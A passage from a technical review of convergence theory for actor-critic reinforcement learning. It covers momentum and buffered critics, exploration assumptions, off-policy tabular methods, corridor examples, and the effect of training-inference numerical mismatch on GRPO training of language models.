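Ordinary momentum would use νuₖ(z) + (1−ν)hₖ₋₁, which lags behind the changing critic. STORM corrects the lag by adding (1−ν)(uₖ(z) − uₖ₋₁(z)), much as Dong and colleagues' method does for the actor. The noise largely cancels in this difference because both updates use the same sample.

For example, suppose the correct average update for an estimate Q is 5 − Q. When Q was 2, the momentum was 3, which was exactly right. Q has now risen to 2.1, so the correct update is 2.9. The new sample has noise of +1, so it gives an update of 3.9 for the new estimate and 4 for the old one. With ν = 0.1, ordinary momentum becomes 0.1 × 3.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.09, while STORM gives 3.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 4) = 3. STORM's error of 0.1 comes only from the noise, whereas ordinary momentum has a further error of 0.09 from the lag.

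### Why the critic also needs a buffer

This correction assumes that the samples come from the same distribution, but in an actor-critic method the distribution changes with the policy. The old momentum hₖ₋₁ estimates an average over the previous distribution, while the subtracted term uₖ₋₁(z) averages over the new one. Even if the noise cancels perfectly, each step adds an error equal to the change in the distribution times the critic's average temporal-difference errors.

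Momentum preserves these errors for about 1/ν steps. In Kumar, Dahan and colleagues' schedule, ν falls like 1/k, so after k steps the errors can accumulate over order k steps. One actor step can shift the distribution by order k^(−1/2), so the accumulated shift can be of order √k. If all constants equal one, this is 100 after 10,000 steps.

The algorithm therefore draws the critic's sample from a buffer that holds the most recent fraction c_b of all samples, while the actor still uses the newest sample. At step k, one new sample can shift the buffer's distribution by at most 2/(c_b k), so the accumulated shift is at most of order 2/c_b. For c_b = 0.1, this is 20 however long the run lasts. The buffer holds 1,000 samples after 10,000 steps and keeps growing, though Kumar, Dahan and colleagues expect a fixed size to work in practice.

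Old samples remain usable because the critic is a table and averages over the current policy's actions in the next state.

The proof treats the next states in the buffer as if they occurred with exactly their true frequencies. But if an action leads to two states with equal probability, ten stored samples may contain seven of one and three of the other, and this imbalance affects the critic's updates each time it draws from the buffer. The proof requires errors that are independent from step to step, and these are not. They shrink like k^(−1/2) for state-action pairs that keep a fixed share of the buffer, so they may not change the rate, but the proof would have to include them.

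In an experiment on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, the algorithm learned faster than Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues' version. The comparison does not include STORM without a buffer, so the only support for the buffer is the worst-case bound, which ignores that successive shifts may cancel. The experiment's step sizes also start at 1, whereas the theory limits the critic's first step to λ/32, where λ is the strength of the critic's pull towards the true values. For a table with 50 entries and γ = 0.9, λ is at most 0.002, so the limit is at most about 0.00006.

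### The lower bound

Kumar, Dahan and colleagues describe a sample complexity of ε⁻² as optimal, citing lower bounds from two papers on regret by Auer, Ortner and Jaksch. To choose between two actions whose average rewards differ by ε, a learner must estimate these averages to within about ε. The error of an average over N noisy rewards is of order 1/√N, so this takes on the order of ε⁻² samples, even with one state and no critic.

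Matching the lower bound in ε does not make the algorithm optimal in other respects. One constant in the critic's error bound is

1445 n²m⁴/((1−γ)¹⁰λ),

for m actions and equal actor and critic step sizes. For the problem in the experiment, it is at least 4 × 10²⁰.

### The exploration assumption

Both analyses assume "sufficient exploration", which means that the average critic update always reduces the error at some minimum rate. Let e(s,a) be the error in the value of each state-action pair, and w(s,a) the probability that the critic samples that pair. The condition is

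Σ w(s,a) e(s,a) [e(s,a) − γE e(s′,a′)] ≥ λ Σ e(s,a)²,

where both sums run over all pairs and a′ is the current policy's action in s′. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues' main text requires a single λ > 0 that works for all policies and all nonzero weights that sum to one.

No such λ exists if there are at least two pairs. Suppose the error is 1 for one pair and 0 for all others. The left side is then at most that pair's weight, while the right side is λ. If the weight is 10⁻⁶, λ can be at most 10⁻⁶, and ever smaller weights rule out every positive value.

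The paper's appendix narrows the assumption to weights above a positive lower limit. This excludes this case but still allows equal weights, for which the condition fails in the earlier two-state example. Raising the limit would not help, because the smallest weight is largest when all the weights are equal.

The proof requires much less. At each iteration, it uses the inequality only for the buffer's weights, the current policy and the critic's current error, and the inequality has to hold only on average over runs.

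Part of this weaker condition is plausible. The argument that makes d safe for TD(0) extends to the buffer if every action is now less than 1/γ times as likely as it was under each policy that contributed samples. The left side is then positive for any nonzero error, as long as the buffer covers all state-action pairs. Action probabilities can therefore grow by up to about 11% at γ = 0.9, but only about 1% at γ = 0.99. Early learning will often exceed these limits, but a policy that is settling down eventually stays within them.

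A fixed λ is harder to justify because it also requires the weights to stay bounded away from zero. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, prove that the on-policy version of the condition, which Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues use, fails near an optimal policy whenever some action is inferior. As the policy improves, it takes inferior actions less often, so the weights of those state-action pairs go to zero. An error confined to one of these pairs again rules out any fixed λ. The same happens in the buffer once the older policies have dropped out.

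The proof could still work if the critic's actual errors never concentrated on rare actions, but there is little reason to expect this, because the critic updates those state-action pairs least. Forcing the policy to take every action with probability at least δ would keep the weights positive if all start states are possible. But the forced actions would lower the return by an amount proportional to δ, so δ would have to shrink with ε. λ would then shrink too, and the sample complexity would rise by some power of 1/ε. The ε⁻³ and ε⁻² rates therefore depend on an assumption that conflicts with convergence to the best policy in almost any problem of interest.

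### Natural actor-critic

Natural actor-critic methods reach the best return with a different update. For a tabular softmax policy, the natural gradient step adds a multiple of the advantage A_θ(s,a) to each parameter, without weighting it by d_θ(s) or π_θ(a|s). The policy therefore learns as fast for rare states and actions as for common ones, provided their advantages are known.

In the example with X and Y, three natural gradient steps of size 1 with exact values are enough. The first raises the probability of working in Y from 10% to 69%, although the agent almost never goes there. Leaving X then has a higher value than staying, and after the third step the agent leaves with probability 0.98.

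Agarwal and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with exact gradients needs at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states or the mismatch. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 20,000 updates. Their bound for ordinary gradient steps on a table of action probabilities is of order D²nm/((1−γ)⁶ε²), where n is the number of states, m is the number of actions and D is the largest ratio d*(s)/ξ(s). For the same γ and ε, with 10 equally likely start states, 5 actions and D = 10, this is 5 × 10¹³ updates if the constant factor is one.

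The difference in rates is smaller with sampled data. Ganesh and colleagues' natural actor-critic needs on the order of ε⁻² samples from a single trajectory, apart from approximation error. Xu and colleagues prove that their ordinary actor-critic finds a stationary point and that their natural version finds a near-optimal policy. The natural version needs fewer samples than earlier natural actor-critic results required, by a factor of about 1/ε.

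The natural gradient step still depends on a critic with accurate value estimates for rarely visited states. In Agarwal and colleagues' bound for policies with features, the mismatch coefficient reappears, multiplying the approximation error. An agent that never enters Y can't learn the value of working there, so its natural gradient contains no more information about that value than its ordinary gradient does.

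## Can the proofs avoid assumptions about every policy the learner visits?

Most of the theorems so far assume properties such as uniform ergodicity and sufficient exploration for policies that the algorithm has not yet produced. Panda and Bhatnagar still made both kinds of assumption in September 2026. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues list seven earlier works that share their exploration condition.

A weaker version of the assumption covers only the policies that appear during the run. Hamza and Chen object that this is circular, because verifying it requires controlling the sequence of policies whose convergence the theorem is meant to establish. An actor often gets stuck because its policy stops exploring, and a proof that assumes every policy in the run explores excludes this failure by assumption.

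Hamza and Chen extend the objection to assumptions about the whole policy class. But whether every policy in a class mixes depends only on the class and the environment, so one could check it without running the algorithm. The weakness of these assumptions is instead that they are often false, as in the earlier example in which the agent stays or moves.

Ju and Lan (2025) note in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* that some rates of order ε⁻² contain a factor that depends on how well each intermediate policy explores, and that this factor can be arbitrarily large.

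### One exploring policy is enough

Hamza and Chen assume only that some policy makes the chain of states irreducible. Nobody has to know this policy, and the algorithm doesn't have to use it. If it exists, any behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state also makes the chain irreducible, because it can follow the same paths with lower probability. If the behaviour policy chooses uniformly between two actions, a ten-step path keeps at least 1/1,024 of its probability under the first policy.

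The behaviour policy's chain may still be periodic, but the learner can remove the periodicity by using each recorded transition a random number of times. The chain then mixes geometrically.

Hamza and Chen also show that exploration requires this assumption, because no algorithm can visit every state infinitely often on one trajectory unless some policy makes the chain irreducible. If a trajectory visits every state infinitely often, then after any visit to a state s it later visits any other state s′. Each transition in between is possible under some action, so a policy that takes every action with positive probability in every state can also get from s to s′. This holds for every pair of states, so that policy makes the chain irreducible.

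The assumption is minimal for this purpose, but a learner may not need to keep visiting every state. If a wrong action can damage a machine beyond repair, the machine can never leave the damaged state and the assumption fails, even though a good policy would never reach that state. Hamza and Chen's guarantee covers the values of all states and actions, so it requires data on all of them.

### Two critics for a fixed behaviour policy

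In Hamza and Chen's algorithm, the agent follows a fixed behaviour policy π_b along one trajectory while it learns a different policy, π. The critic is a table of Q-values that starts at zero. After each transition from s to s′ under action a, the algorithm updates both parts once:

- The actor moves π a fraction ω of the way towards a target policy that favours actions with high estimates.
- The critic changes its entry for (s,a) by α times the temporal-difference error and leaves all other entries alone.

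The target policy can come from a softmax of the estimates, a mostly greedy choice or a natural gradient step. A temperature parameter controls how strongly the target policy favours the highest estimate. If the target is fully greedy and ω = 0.01, one update raises the probability of the better of two equally likely actions from 0.5 to 0.505.

The critic has to evaluate π although the next action a′ comes from π_b. One version of the critic uses importance sampling, multiplying the estimate for (s′,a′) by π(a′|s′)/π_b(a′|s′). The other, expected TD, ignores a′ and averages the estimates for all actions at s′, weighted by their probabilities under π.

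For example, suppose the critic's estimates for the two actions in s′ are 10 and 0, π takes the first action with probability 0.9, and π_b chooses uniformly. Expected TD uses the value 9. Importance sampling uses 1.8 × 10 = 18 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 9 but is much noisier. The ratios can also make the critic's estimates grow without a fixed bound, which complicates the proof. Expected TD keeps the estimates between 0 and 1/(1−γ) for rewards between 0 and 1, but it must sum over all actions at every step.

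With step sizes of order 1/t, the mean squared distance between the last policy's Q-values and the optimal ones is of order (log T)/T after T transitions. Reducing the distance to ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻² log(1/ε) transitions. In Hamza and Chen's comparison of single-loop methods, the only earlier guarantee of a near-optimal last policy from one trajectory requires on the order of ε⁻⁶ transitions. If the constants are one and ε = 0.01, the earlier bound is 10¹² transitions and the new one is about 46,000.

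Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning*, had already proved a rate of ε⁻² for the last policy of an off-policy method, without the logarithm. Their critic also takes only one step per policy update, but it averages that step over a batch of transitions, whose size they adjust during the run. Hamza and Chen use a single transition per update.

The algorithm is also close to Q-learning, which learns the value of the best action directly. If the actor moved all the way to the greedy policy at every step, expected TD would be Q-learning. Theorists had already proved a rate of ε⁻² for Q-learning with an irreducible behaviour policy, and Hamza and Chen set out to show that actor-critic methods need no stronger assumptions.

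### Two errors that shrink together

The proof tracks V, the squared distance between the current policy's Q-values and the optimal ones, and W, half the critic's squared error. Hamza and Chen measure W with a fixed set of weights on the state-action pairs. Apart from noise and temperature terms, the two inequalities have the form

V_new ≤ (1 − ω(1−γ))V + ωCW,

W_new ≤ (1 − αk)W + ½ω(1−γ)V.

The first comes from policy iteration, in which each greedy step brings the values closer to the optimum. The constant C measures how much critic error disturbs this progress. In the second, k measures how fast the critic learns, and the last term appears because the critic's target changes with the policy.

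Adding the inequalities leaves V with a factor of 1 − ½ω(1−γ) and W with a factor of 1 − αk + ωC. If the actor is slow enough relative to the critic, W's factor is no larger than V's, so V + W shrinks at every step. Hamza and Chen call this property cross-domination. Like the small-gain argument, it requires each error to have only a weak effect on the other, but it bounds the distance from the best policy instead of bounding the gradient.

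The proof needs no assumption about the learned policies, because π_b alone determines how often the critic updates each entry. The states also form a single fixed Markov chain, so the proof doesn't have to account for a state distribution that changes with the actor.

However, the critic's inequality has a gap. Hamza and Chen state that one set of weights makes W shrink on average whatever policy the critic evaluates, but this fails even with one state and two actions that the behaviour policy takes equally often. Suppose γ = 0.9, the critic's errors are 2 and 1, and the policy under evaluation always takes the first action. Both errors then move towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With a step size of 1, they become 1.9 and 1.4 on average, and the sum of their squares rises from 5 to 5.57. A larger weight on the first action would fix this case, but the same problem would then occur for the policy that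 always takes the second.

The largest error does shrink, from 2 to 1.9. With a tabular critic, the average update shrinks the largest error under every policy, and Khodadadian and colleagues based their earlier off-policy proof on this fact. Repairing the proof this way would probably preserve the rate in ε but could change the constants.

### Assumptions that fail for tables

Hamza and Chen argue that results for critics with features do not carry over to tabular critics, even though a table is a special case of features. One reason is the conflict described earlier between the usual exploration condition and convergence to an optimal policy. Khodadadian and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, noting that the assumptions in several earlier papers keep every action's probability above a fixed level, which rules out convergence to a deterministic optimal policy.

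Hamza and Chen's proof of this conflict applies to critics that estimate Q-values, but they also apply it to Olshevsky and Gharesifard, whose critic estimates state values. A state-value critic gets data about a state whichever action the agent takes there, so in a discounted problem the condition can hold even for a deterministic optimal policy, as long as that policy keeps visiting every state.

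Their other reason is that many proofs require ∇log π to be bounded. If the actor's parameters are the action probabilities, the derivative of log π is 1/π, which is 1,000 for an action with probability 0.001. But for a softmax table, the norm of ∇log π never exceeds √2, so this objection depends on how the table is parameterized.

### A corridor with 21 states

In Hamza and Chen's result, the difficulty of exploration appears in the constants instead of the assumptions. An example is a corridor with states 0 to 20. "Right" moves the agent one state forward, or keeps it in place at state 20, and "left" sends it back to 0. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. The agent can get from any state to any other, so the assumption holds.

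In the long run, the agent's position is the number of times in a row it has just chosen right, up to 20. The stationary probability of state 20 is therefore 2⁻²⁰, or about one visit per million steps. Starting from 0, the agent needs about 2.1 million steps on average to first reach state 20, while an agent that always chose right would need 20.

Slow mixing is not the cause, because the mixing time is 2 steps and the state distribution is exactly μ after 20 steps from any start. A process can mix this quickly and still hardly ever visit the state that matters.

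Suppose state 20 gives a reward of 1 per step and all other states give 0. Until the learner first visits state 20, the critic's table contains only zeros, so the learner has no reason to prefer moving right. Hamza and Chen's bound contains a factor of μ_min⁻⁴ with expected TD and μ_min⁻⁵ with importance sampling, where μ_min is the smallest stationary probability. Here these factors are about 10²⁴ and 10³⁰. If we include the other stated factors at γ = 0.9 but omit logarithms in ε and unspecified constants, the bounds are about 5 × 10⁴²ε⁻² and 2 × 10⁵²ε⁻² transitions. The algorithm probably needs far fewer, but no learner can discover the reward from these data until they include a visit to state 20.

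The two step sizes shrink at the same rate, so the method counts as single-timescale. But under the values the proof guarantees, the actor's step size in the corridor must be about 10²¹ times smaller than the critic's. To set this ratio, the user also needs a lower bound on μ_min, which again requires some knowledge of the stationary distribution.

If the agent followed a behaviour policy of choosing right 95% of the time, μ_min would rise to about 0.019 and μ_min⁻⁴ would fall to about 8 million. However, choosing this policy in advance requires knowing that the reward lies to the right.

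A fixed behaviour policy doesn't change in response to what the learner discovers. Even after the critic has learned about the reward, the agent still returns to 0 half the time and earns about one reward per million steps. But since the fixed policy collects the data, a bad learned policy can't cut off the supply.

The restriction to tables is hard to remove because off-policy TD can diverge with features, as in the two-state example by Sutton, Mahmood and White. Hamza and Chen mention gradient-based critics as a remedy, but these already have two interdependent sets of parameters. The actor adds a third, and the proof would have to control all three.

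### The earlier off-policy method

Khodadadian and colleagues had used a fixed behaviour policy for the same purpose. Their natural actor-critic also learns from a single trajectory, without the restarts they criticise in other work. They assume that the behaviour policy takes every action with positive probability and makes the chain irreducible and aperiodic.

The Q-trace critic adds up temporal-difference errors over several steps, multiplying them by importance ratios. The products of these ratios can become very large. If the behaviour policy chooses uniformly between two actions and the learned policy is deterministic, the product of ten ratios is 1,024 when the behaviour policy chooses the learned policy's action all ten times, and 0 otherwise. Q-trace therefore limits the ratios in these products and the ratio inside each temporal-difference error. The first limit reduces noise without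 changing the values to which the critic converges. The second can bias those values unless it is at least 1/π_b,min, where π_b,min is the behaviour policy's smallest action probability.

The method has a double loop, with about 1/ε actor updates, each using on the order of ε⁻² critic steps. It therefore needs on the order of ε⁻³ transitions, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its guarantee covers a policy picked at random from the run. Hamza and Chen improve the exponent and the guarantee's choice of policy, but not the constants. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the older bound is about 4 × 10³⁰ε⁻³, which is lower than Hamza and Chen's unless ε is below about 10⁻¹².

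Khodadadian and colleagues also considered reusing one set of about ε⁻² transitions for every actor update, which would reduce the total to ε⁻². In a test with five states and three actions, the algorithm converged with fresh data but not with reused data.

### Letting the learned policy collect the data

Another option is to follow the current policy but add random actions at a rate that falls to zero. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for several agents learning at once. Its condition applies to the chain in which all agents act uniformly at random, rather than to the chain of every policy in the run.

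In the corridor, this kind of exploration can do worse than a uniform behaviour policy. If the current policy always goes left and the agent acts uniformly at random 10% of the time, it goes right with probability 0.05. The chance of going right 20 times in a row is about 10⁻²⁶.

Ju and Lan collect data with the current policy and assume that some optimal policy explores sufficiently. This is a property of the problem, so their bound of order ε⁻² has no factor that depends on the intermediate policies. In the tabular case, a stopping rule based on the data determines how long to evaluate each policy, so the user need not supply a mixing time. In their experiments, the rule needed 34 to 485 times fewer samples per evaluation. The corridor probably violates their assumption, because an optimal agent reaches state 20 and never leaves.

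### Optimism about unfamiliar actions

In *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026) direct the agent towards actions whose value is still uncertain. They study episodes of H steps from a fixed start state. The rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, with weights that the learner does not know.

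The critic fits a regression to past episodes by gradient descent and adds random noise to each step, a technique called Langevin Monte Carlo. It repeats the fit several times and uses the highest estimate for each action. The fits differ more for actions with little data, so the highest estimates for those actions are probably too high. The actor then favours those actions, and the next episodes supply the missing data.

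The proof splits the total shortfall over all episodes into three parts. The first comes from the actor's slow adjustment to the critic's estimates. The second comes from the critic's errors along the optimal policy's path, but optimism keeps this part at or below zero. The third comes from overestimates along the learner's own path, which shrink as the learner gathers data there. The critic's errors at unvisited states therefore cannot add to the shortfall, so the bound needs no mismatch coefficient or coverage assumption.

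The actor is a softmax policy with linear scores. After each natural gradient step, the actor fits the new scores by regression on a small, fixed set of state-action pairs. Lin and colleagues assume that the policy features can represent the new scores almost exactly and that the regression comes close to its best fit. Any remaining error adds to the shortfall.

The method needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ episodes if it collects new ones for every policy, and ε⁻² if it keeps all past episodes and adds one per update. In the second version, each episode comes from the policy that was current at the time, so the learned policy shapes the data, even though Lin and colleagues call this version off-policy.

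With a separate feature for each state-action pair, H = 40, and all constants set to one, the second bound for the corridor is about 8 × 10¹²ε⁻² episodes. This is also far too large to be useful, but it grows much more slowly with the length of the corridor than μ_min⁻⁴ does under the uniform behaviour policy. Doubling both the corridor and the horizon multiplies the second bound by about 230, while doubling the corridor multiplies μ_min⁻⁴ by about 10²⁴.

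| Work | Policy that collects the data | Main condition | Rate, up to logarithms | Guaranteed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodadadian and colleagues | fixed | behaviour chain irreducible and aperiodic | ε⁻³ transitions | random iterate |
| Hamza and Chen | fixed | some policy makes the chain irreducible | ε⁻² transitions | last |
| Ju and Lan | current | some optimal policy explores sufficiently | ε⁻² transitions | last |
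| Lin and colleagues, all episodes kept | current | linear model with known features, adequate policy features | ε⁻² episodes | random iterate |

Lin and colleagues' method also depends on returning to the start after every episode. Ju and Lan point out that methods for episodic problems avoid exploration constants by combining bonuses for unfamiliar actions with such resets, which are unavailable to an agent that follows one unbroken trajectory.

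## How far do the assumptions hold for agents that produce their own data?

Training systems differ mainly in how freely they can restart. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a task and reset any of them. A robot or industrial controller in continuous operation has a single stream of experience. A continual learner also has a single stream, in which it must learn one task after another. In reinforcement learning of language models, the trainer draws each starting prompt from a fixed set, but later states depend on what the model writes.

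The table gives a rough verdict for a typical system of each kind.

| Assumption | Simulator with resets | Robot or controller | Continual learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | holds between copies, fails within one | fails | fails | holds between responses, fails within one |
| States from the current policy's μ or d | approximately, if resets are spread out | approximately, if the policy changes slowly | fails during a long task | approximately, if weights and software match |
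| Fast mixing under every policy | approximately, because resets erase the past | depends on the system | fails | approximately, because each prompt is a reset |
| Irreducible chain | holds for states reachable from the start | fails after irreversible actions | holds only if tasks return | holds on paper |
| Sufficient exploration by every policy | fails near a deterministic policy | fails near a deterministic policy | fails | fails |
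| Environment with fixed rules | holds | approximately | only if the state includes the task | holds with an automatic grader, may fail with users |
| Learned critic | usually | usually | often | often none |

### Simulators that restart together

Copies of a simulator with separate random numbers provide independent samples, but their states can still have the wrong distribution. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studies a common arrangement for PPO in which all copies start together, episodes last H steps, and the algorithm updates the policy after every K steps. The first batch contains only the first K steps of the task, the second only the next K, and so on. At H = 100 and K = 4, each part of the task comes up once every 25 updates, and the networks may forget it in between.

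A process that restarts every H steps is periodic, so its state distribution never converges to μ, which weights all times in the episode equally. Bharthulwar and colleagues start the parallel copies of the environment at different points in the episode. If these starting points are uniformly distributed and the policy is fixed, the states in each batch follow μ.

They compared the two arrangements on a task in which a simulated robot arm stacks one cube on another. The table shows the average final reward over three runs of 100 million steps each.

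| Steps per update, K | Resets together | Staggered resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Staggering helps only when K is small. It also made little difference for a simulated walking humanoid, because its unpredictable falls already spread out the resets. Adding more copies does not solve the problem. When a humanoid had to carry a box, PPO with simultaneous resets took much longer to converge with 6,144 copies than with fewer, while PPO with staggered resets kept converging faster as copies were added.

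Successive steps within one copy are still correlated. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) reports that PPO reached the same final performance when it trained on only part of each batch, and attributes this to correlation. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the batch might have been larger than PPO needed even if its samples had been independent.

### Policies that become deterministic

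Optimal policies are usually deterministic, so successful learning tends to remove the exploration that many proofs assume. Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER*, say that stationary distributions do not apply to their setting, where each sample is a whole episode and the policy becomes greedier over time.

The proof uses one complete episode per update and includes the time step in the state. A controlled Markov process, whose next value can depend on the current parameters, accounts for everything else that changes: the previous parameters, a greediness setting that rises from 1 to a limit β, and a regularisation setting that falls to zero. These settings converge, so a two-timescale argument still works, even for neural networks.

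Every policy produces some distribution of states over an episode, and a process that restarts after each episode has a stationary distribution μ, so the objection to stationary distributions is too broad if taken literally. But the proof requires no assumption about how fast states approach μ within a run.

In exchange, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a local minimum of the training losses near the starting parameters. It gives no convergence rate, and therefore no sample complexity bound. It also doesn't cover fully deterministic policies, because β is finite. If greediness multiplies the scores in a softmax over two actions whose scores differ by 1, raising greediness from 1 to 10 increases the better action's probability from 73% to 99.995%.

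Nearly deterministic policies also violate the assumption that ∇log π is bounded. Robot policies often draw each action from a normal distribution around a learned mean. The derivative of log π with respect to that mean has a typical size of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation, so it grows from 2 at σ = 0.5 to 100 at σ = 0.01. This derivative multiplies any noise in the estimated advantage.

### Controllers that cannot restart

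The average-reward objective suits a controller that runs continuously, and it avoids the mismatch between μ and d. The single-trajectory theorems still require that the agent can recover from its actions and that the environment's rules stay fixed.

*Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every policy's chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent set of states. They say that adding a tiny constant to every transition probability makes any problem satisfy this, with an equally tiny effect on each policy's return. That is wrong if some actions are irreversible. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and 0 once it is broken, it can never be repaired, and a careful policy never breaks it. That policy's average reward is 1. If we add the same tiny probability of switching in each direction, the machine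 is broken half the time in the long run, so the average falls to 0.5 however small the constant is.

Environments that respond to the agent cause a different problem. In the warehouse example, customers who find an item out of stock might buy elsewhere for months. Future demand then depends on past stock too, so current stock alone is no longer a valid state. Adding customer goodwill to the state would solve this if the warehouse could observe it, but mixing would become slower. If 1% of the remaining loss of goodwill recovers each period, a quarter of the original loss remains after 138 periods. If customers or competitors keep learning, their behaviour may never settle, and there may be no stationary distribution to sample from.

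### Mixing times in continual learning

Riemer and colleagues measured how long an agent must run before its average reward stays within a given error of the long-run average. They joined seven Atari games into one environment that switches to a random game every τ_g steps, and did the same with five simulated robots. Pretrained policies played throughout, each on its own game, so the agents were not learning.

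At τ_g = 1,000, the measured times grew linearly as the number of games increased from two to six. With all seven games, they also grew linearly as τ_g increased from 1,000 to 30,000. With seven games and τ_g = 10,000, runs shorter than 70,000 steps gave errors above 30%. Many continual-learning studies use six games of 50 million steps each. Riemer and colleagues extrapolate that this setup would need about 5 billion steps for a 10% error and 15 billion for a 5% error.

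Those figures correspond to 100 and 300 consecutive games. Halving the error would double the time if only the choice of first game mattered, and quadruple it if random variation in the order of games dominated. The extrapolated time triples, so the measurements probably reflect both slow mixing and sampling noise.

In this benchmark, the state distribution cannot get close to μ before the first switch, so the mixing time τ is at least about 50 million steps. With that value, Patel and colleagues' bound of order τ²/ε⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹⁹ samples at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The agent cannot lower this minimum mixing time by changing its policy, because each game lasts equally long under every policy.

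A second experiment trained an agent to reach goals in a 10×10×10 grid, with a new goal every τ_g steps. When there were many goals and τ_g was large, the agent did little better than random. However, training lasted only 10,000 steps, so the agent saw one goal at τ_g = 10,000 and at most ten at τ_g = 1,000, while the full set contained up to 1,000 goals. It may have failed because it had never practised most of them.

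Old data can help because a buffer with data from every game resembles μ more closely than data from the current game does, even though the actions came from older policies. Riemer and colleagues think this partly explains why replaying old data reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills on earlier tasks.

### Language models without a critic

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model cannot undo a token, but each new prompt resets the state. Generating responses to randomly chosen prompts is enough to sample from the current policy's state distribution, so slow mixing is not a concern.

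Exploration is much harder. A softmax policy gives every token some probability, so every text is reachable and Hamza and Chen's irreducibility condition holds. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniformly random policy would produce a particular ten-token text with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so any bound that depends on μ_min is useless.

Many current methods also have no learned critic. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, describe group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used example. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives the advantage

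(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant).

Every token in the response has this same advantage.

Actor-critic theorems therefore apply only partly to GRPO. The policy gradient theorem, the smoothness argument for the actor and the need to sample states from the right distribution still apply. Critic error, approximation error, the critic's condition number and the ratio of timescales do not matter. PPO with a value network is still an actor-critic method, but linear or tabular theory describes it only loosely.

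GRPO has two biases of its own. It averages over the tokens in each response, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response. This resembles the mistake of giving every trajectory the same weight when sampling from d. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. In large groups with rewards of 0 or 1, this multiplies a prompt's weight by 2 at a success rate of 50% and by about 10 at 1%. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) uses a variant that removes both biases.

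Neither version can learn from a reward it never receives. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. All the advantages in such a group are zero.

### The same weights, different probabilities

Most systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The data then come from a slightly different policy than the one the trainer is updating.

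*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect by using a generation program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With REINFORCE on a 30-billion-parameter model, the run using ordinary software began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534.

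With GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the matched run kept a training reward of about 0.93. With ordinary software, the reward fell to about 0.4 when one program supplied the old probabilities, and to almost zero after more than 1,600 steps when the other did. The two programs' token probabilities differed little on average, but for a few tokens they differed by a factor of almost 2.7.

Qi and colleagues trace the mismatch to BF16, a 16-bit number format standard in training. Just above 1, BF16 represents numbers in steps of 0.0078, whereas the older FP16 format has steps of 0.00098. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

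The tests of the formats used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a good algorithm should be able to solve nearly all of them. Several of the tests ran in two software frameworks.

| Training | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with token-level correction, BF16 | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
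| GRPO with whole-response correction, BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance sampling, FP16 | 99% | stable |

The corrections in the GRPO rows also increase training compute by about 25%. FP16 avoids this increase, but its narrower range may cause problems in very large models.

### Correcting tokens and correcting states

Importance sampling can partly correct the mismatch by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this corrects the mismatch in the choice of the next token, but not in the distribution of the preceding text. Importance sampling had the same limitation in Sutton, Mahmood and White's two-state example.

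Correcting the states as well requires multiplying the ratios of all tokens so far, which can produce extreme weights. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.01, then 1,000 weighted responses of 8,000 tokens each give about as much precision as 450 unweighted ones. With a standard deviation of 0.03, they give about as much precision as one unweighted response.

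Even single-token ratios can be very noisy. Yu and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, so a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used. For one trained model, exact token-level correction raised their bound on the gradient's mean squared error to more than 20 times its uncorrected value.

The method therefore limits the ratio to 1 + λ(1−p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token and λ is a constant. At λ = 1, the limit is 1.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.9 for one with probability 0.1. On each of three models, this method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks of the methods tested.

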